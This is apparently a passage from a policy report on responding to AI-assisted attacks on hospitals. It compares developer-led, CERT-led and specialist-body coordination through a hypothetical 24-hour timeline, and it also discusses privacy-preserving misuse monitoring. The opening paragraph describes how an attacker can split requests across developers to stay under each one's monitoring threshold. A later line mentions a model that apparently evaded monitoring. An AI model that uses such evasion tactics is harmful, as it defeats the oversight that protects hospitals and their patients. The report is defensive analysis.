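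An attacker can also spread the work across several developers' systems so that no developer sees enough to worry about. Suppose each developer's monitor raises an alarm at 20 suspicious requests an hour. An attacker who makes 60 an hour, split evenly among four developers, sends 15 to each and sets off no alarm. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement could help once one company notices something, because the others would then know what to search for, but it is unclear whether the agreement covers ordinary criminals. This is a good argument for a central body that can ask every developer at once. The experts interviewed by Gekker and colleagues ranked dedicated systems for sharing threats and incidents as the second most important AI security priority.

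Election teams mostly read public posts, while AI investigators may have to read private conversations about someone's health, work or marriage. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Clio system as evidence that a company can monitor use while protecting privacy. Clio uses a model to summarize and group conversations, so staff can look for patterns without reading them individually. This helps staff search for misuse, but to investigate it, someone has to read the attacker's conversations and learn which login the hospital should disable. The developer could restrict this reading to suspended accounts and give each victim only the parts about its own network. A government agency would create a much larger privacy risk if it collected conversations from every developer, so it should instead request specific facts and need a court's permission to obtain full records.

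A CERT's warning about a software flaw usually comes with a patch, but no patch will remove an intruder who logs in with a nurse's password. An AI developer can tighten its filter for all users at once, which is faster than waiting for thousands of organizations to install an update, but this doesn't help a hospital that already has an intruder in its network.

Patching also takes longer than it sounds. In November 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) posted a letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force. The letter warned that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months, and that organizations also need ways to protect exposed systems immediately. In June, President Trump had ordered an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws (Mayer Brown, 2026). The clearinghouse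 could help when an AI-assisted attacker uses such a flaw, but not when the attacker has a stolen password.

### Twenty-four hours and two hospitals

A hypothetical case shows how the three arrangements might work. At 02:00 in California, an analyst at an AI developer confirms that three accounts are using its model inside two hospital networks. One is in Ohio, where it is 05:00, and the other is in Germany, where it is 11:00. The attacker has stolen staff logins and also has accounts with a second AI developer. None of the responders knows that the attacker plans to encrypt both networks at 08:00 California time. Each hospital needs two hours to shut the attacker out once its staff believe the warning.

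Under all three arrangements, the analyst saves the logs and suspends the three accounts at 02:10, because the evidence is well above the threshold for such a narrow measure. The next steps depend on who leads. All times are California time.

| Time | Developer leads | National CERT leads | Specialist body coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:30 | Staff look up the hospitals' phone numbers | The developer calls CISA | The developer calls the body |
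| 03:00 | The night operator in Ohio takes a message; the German switchboard suspects a scam | CISA reaches the Ohio hospital's security chief and calls Germany's CERT | The body calls CISA and asks other developers to search for the attacker |
| 03:30 | The developer emails the second developer's general security address | Germany's CERT reaches the German hospital | CISA reaches the Ohio hospital and calls Germany's CERT |
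| 04:00 | Ohio's on-call engineer calls back | CISA asks the developer to explain the agent's logs | Germany's CERT reaches the German hospital; the second developer closes the attacker's accounts |
| 05:00–06:00 | The German hospital accepts the warning (05:00); Ohio shuts the intruder out (06:00) | Ohio (05:00) and Germany (05:30) shut the intruder out | Ohio (05:30) and Germany (06:00) shut the intruder out |
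| 07:00 | Germany shuts the intruder out | The second developer closes the attacker's accounts after a call from CISA | The body and both CERTs discuss the wording of a wider warning |
| 10:00 | The second developer reads the email and closes the accounts | Health-ISAC has already alerted other hospitals | Health-ISAC alerts other hospitals |
| 14:00 | The developer sends both CERTs a written account, and they start looking for other victims | CISA asks for the full logs, and the developer's lawyers review the request | The body obtains the logs under its legal powers |
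| 02:00 the next day | The CERTs are still checking other hospitals | The lawyers agree to release part of the logs | The 24-hour legal deadline for notice passes, long after the phone call |

The times are guesses, but the causes of delay are realistic. A developer that leads alone loses time persuading strangers that its call is genuine. In that case, the German hospital shuts the intruder out only an hour before the planned encryption, so another 90 minutes of hesitation at the switchboard would have made the warning too late. With CISA in charge, both hospitals are safe at least two and a half hours before the encryption, but CISA needs until 07:00 to get the second developer to act. The specialist body gets the second developer to act three hours earlier, but it reaches the hospitals half an hour later than CISA would because it adds a handover. It also has no authority abroad, so the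 German hospital still depends on Germany's CERT.

A late first call would do more damage than choosing the wrong leader. If the developer waited six hours, as in Ortega's power grid example, the specialist body would hear of the attack at 08:00, just as the encryption began. If the response then took as long as before, the hospitals would shut the intruder out at 11:00 and 11:30. The delay would be equally harmful with CISA in charge.

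The developer could also call CISA and the specialist body at the same time. This would take one extra phone call and achieve the best times in the table, with the hospitals safe by 05:30 and the attacker's accounts at the second developer closed at 04:00. In a hospital attack, the national CERT should still keep the list of victims, because most of the remaining work is with hospitals and foreign CERTs. The specialist body is a better lead when nobody has broken into a network, for example when a customer seeks help with a pathogen. A country without such a body could get part of the benefit if developers exchanged their duty officers' phone numbers.

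A 2026 proposal for the first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident divides the work by stage. In the first six hours, the developer saves its logs, pauses access where it can, and records what happened without settling on an explanation. By hour 24, an independent evaluator is checking the developer's account. Between hours 24 and 48, experts diagnose the problem and officials decide what to do, including whether to warn other developers and foreign governments. On the third day, the focus shifts to communicating with the public.

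That schedule would be too slow for the two hospitals, since the encryption would start at hour six and the decisions about warnings would come at least 18 hours later. But the proposal treats the periods as shifts in emphasis, and it is meant for a different kind of incident, in which a model seems to have written a working attack and evaded monitoring, but nobody yet knows whether it did. A day of outside checking makes sense in that case.

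The proposal separates technical judgment from public decisions, which is useful even at 3 a.m. The developer's engineers can estimate how likely the intruder is to still be inside the network. The hospital and health officials should decide whether to take the network offline and send ambulances elsewhere.
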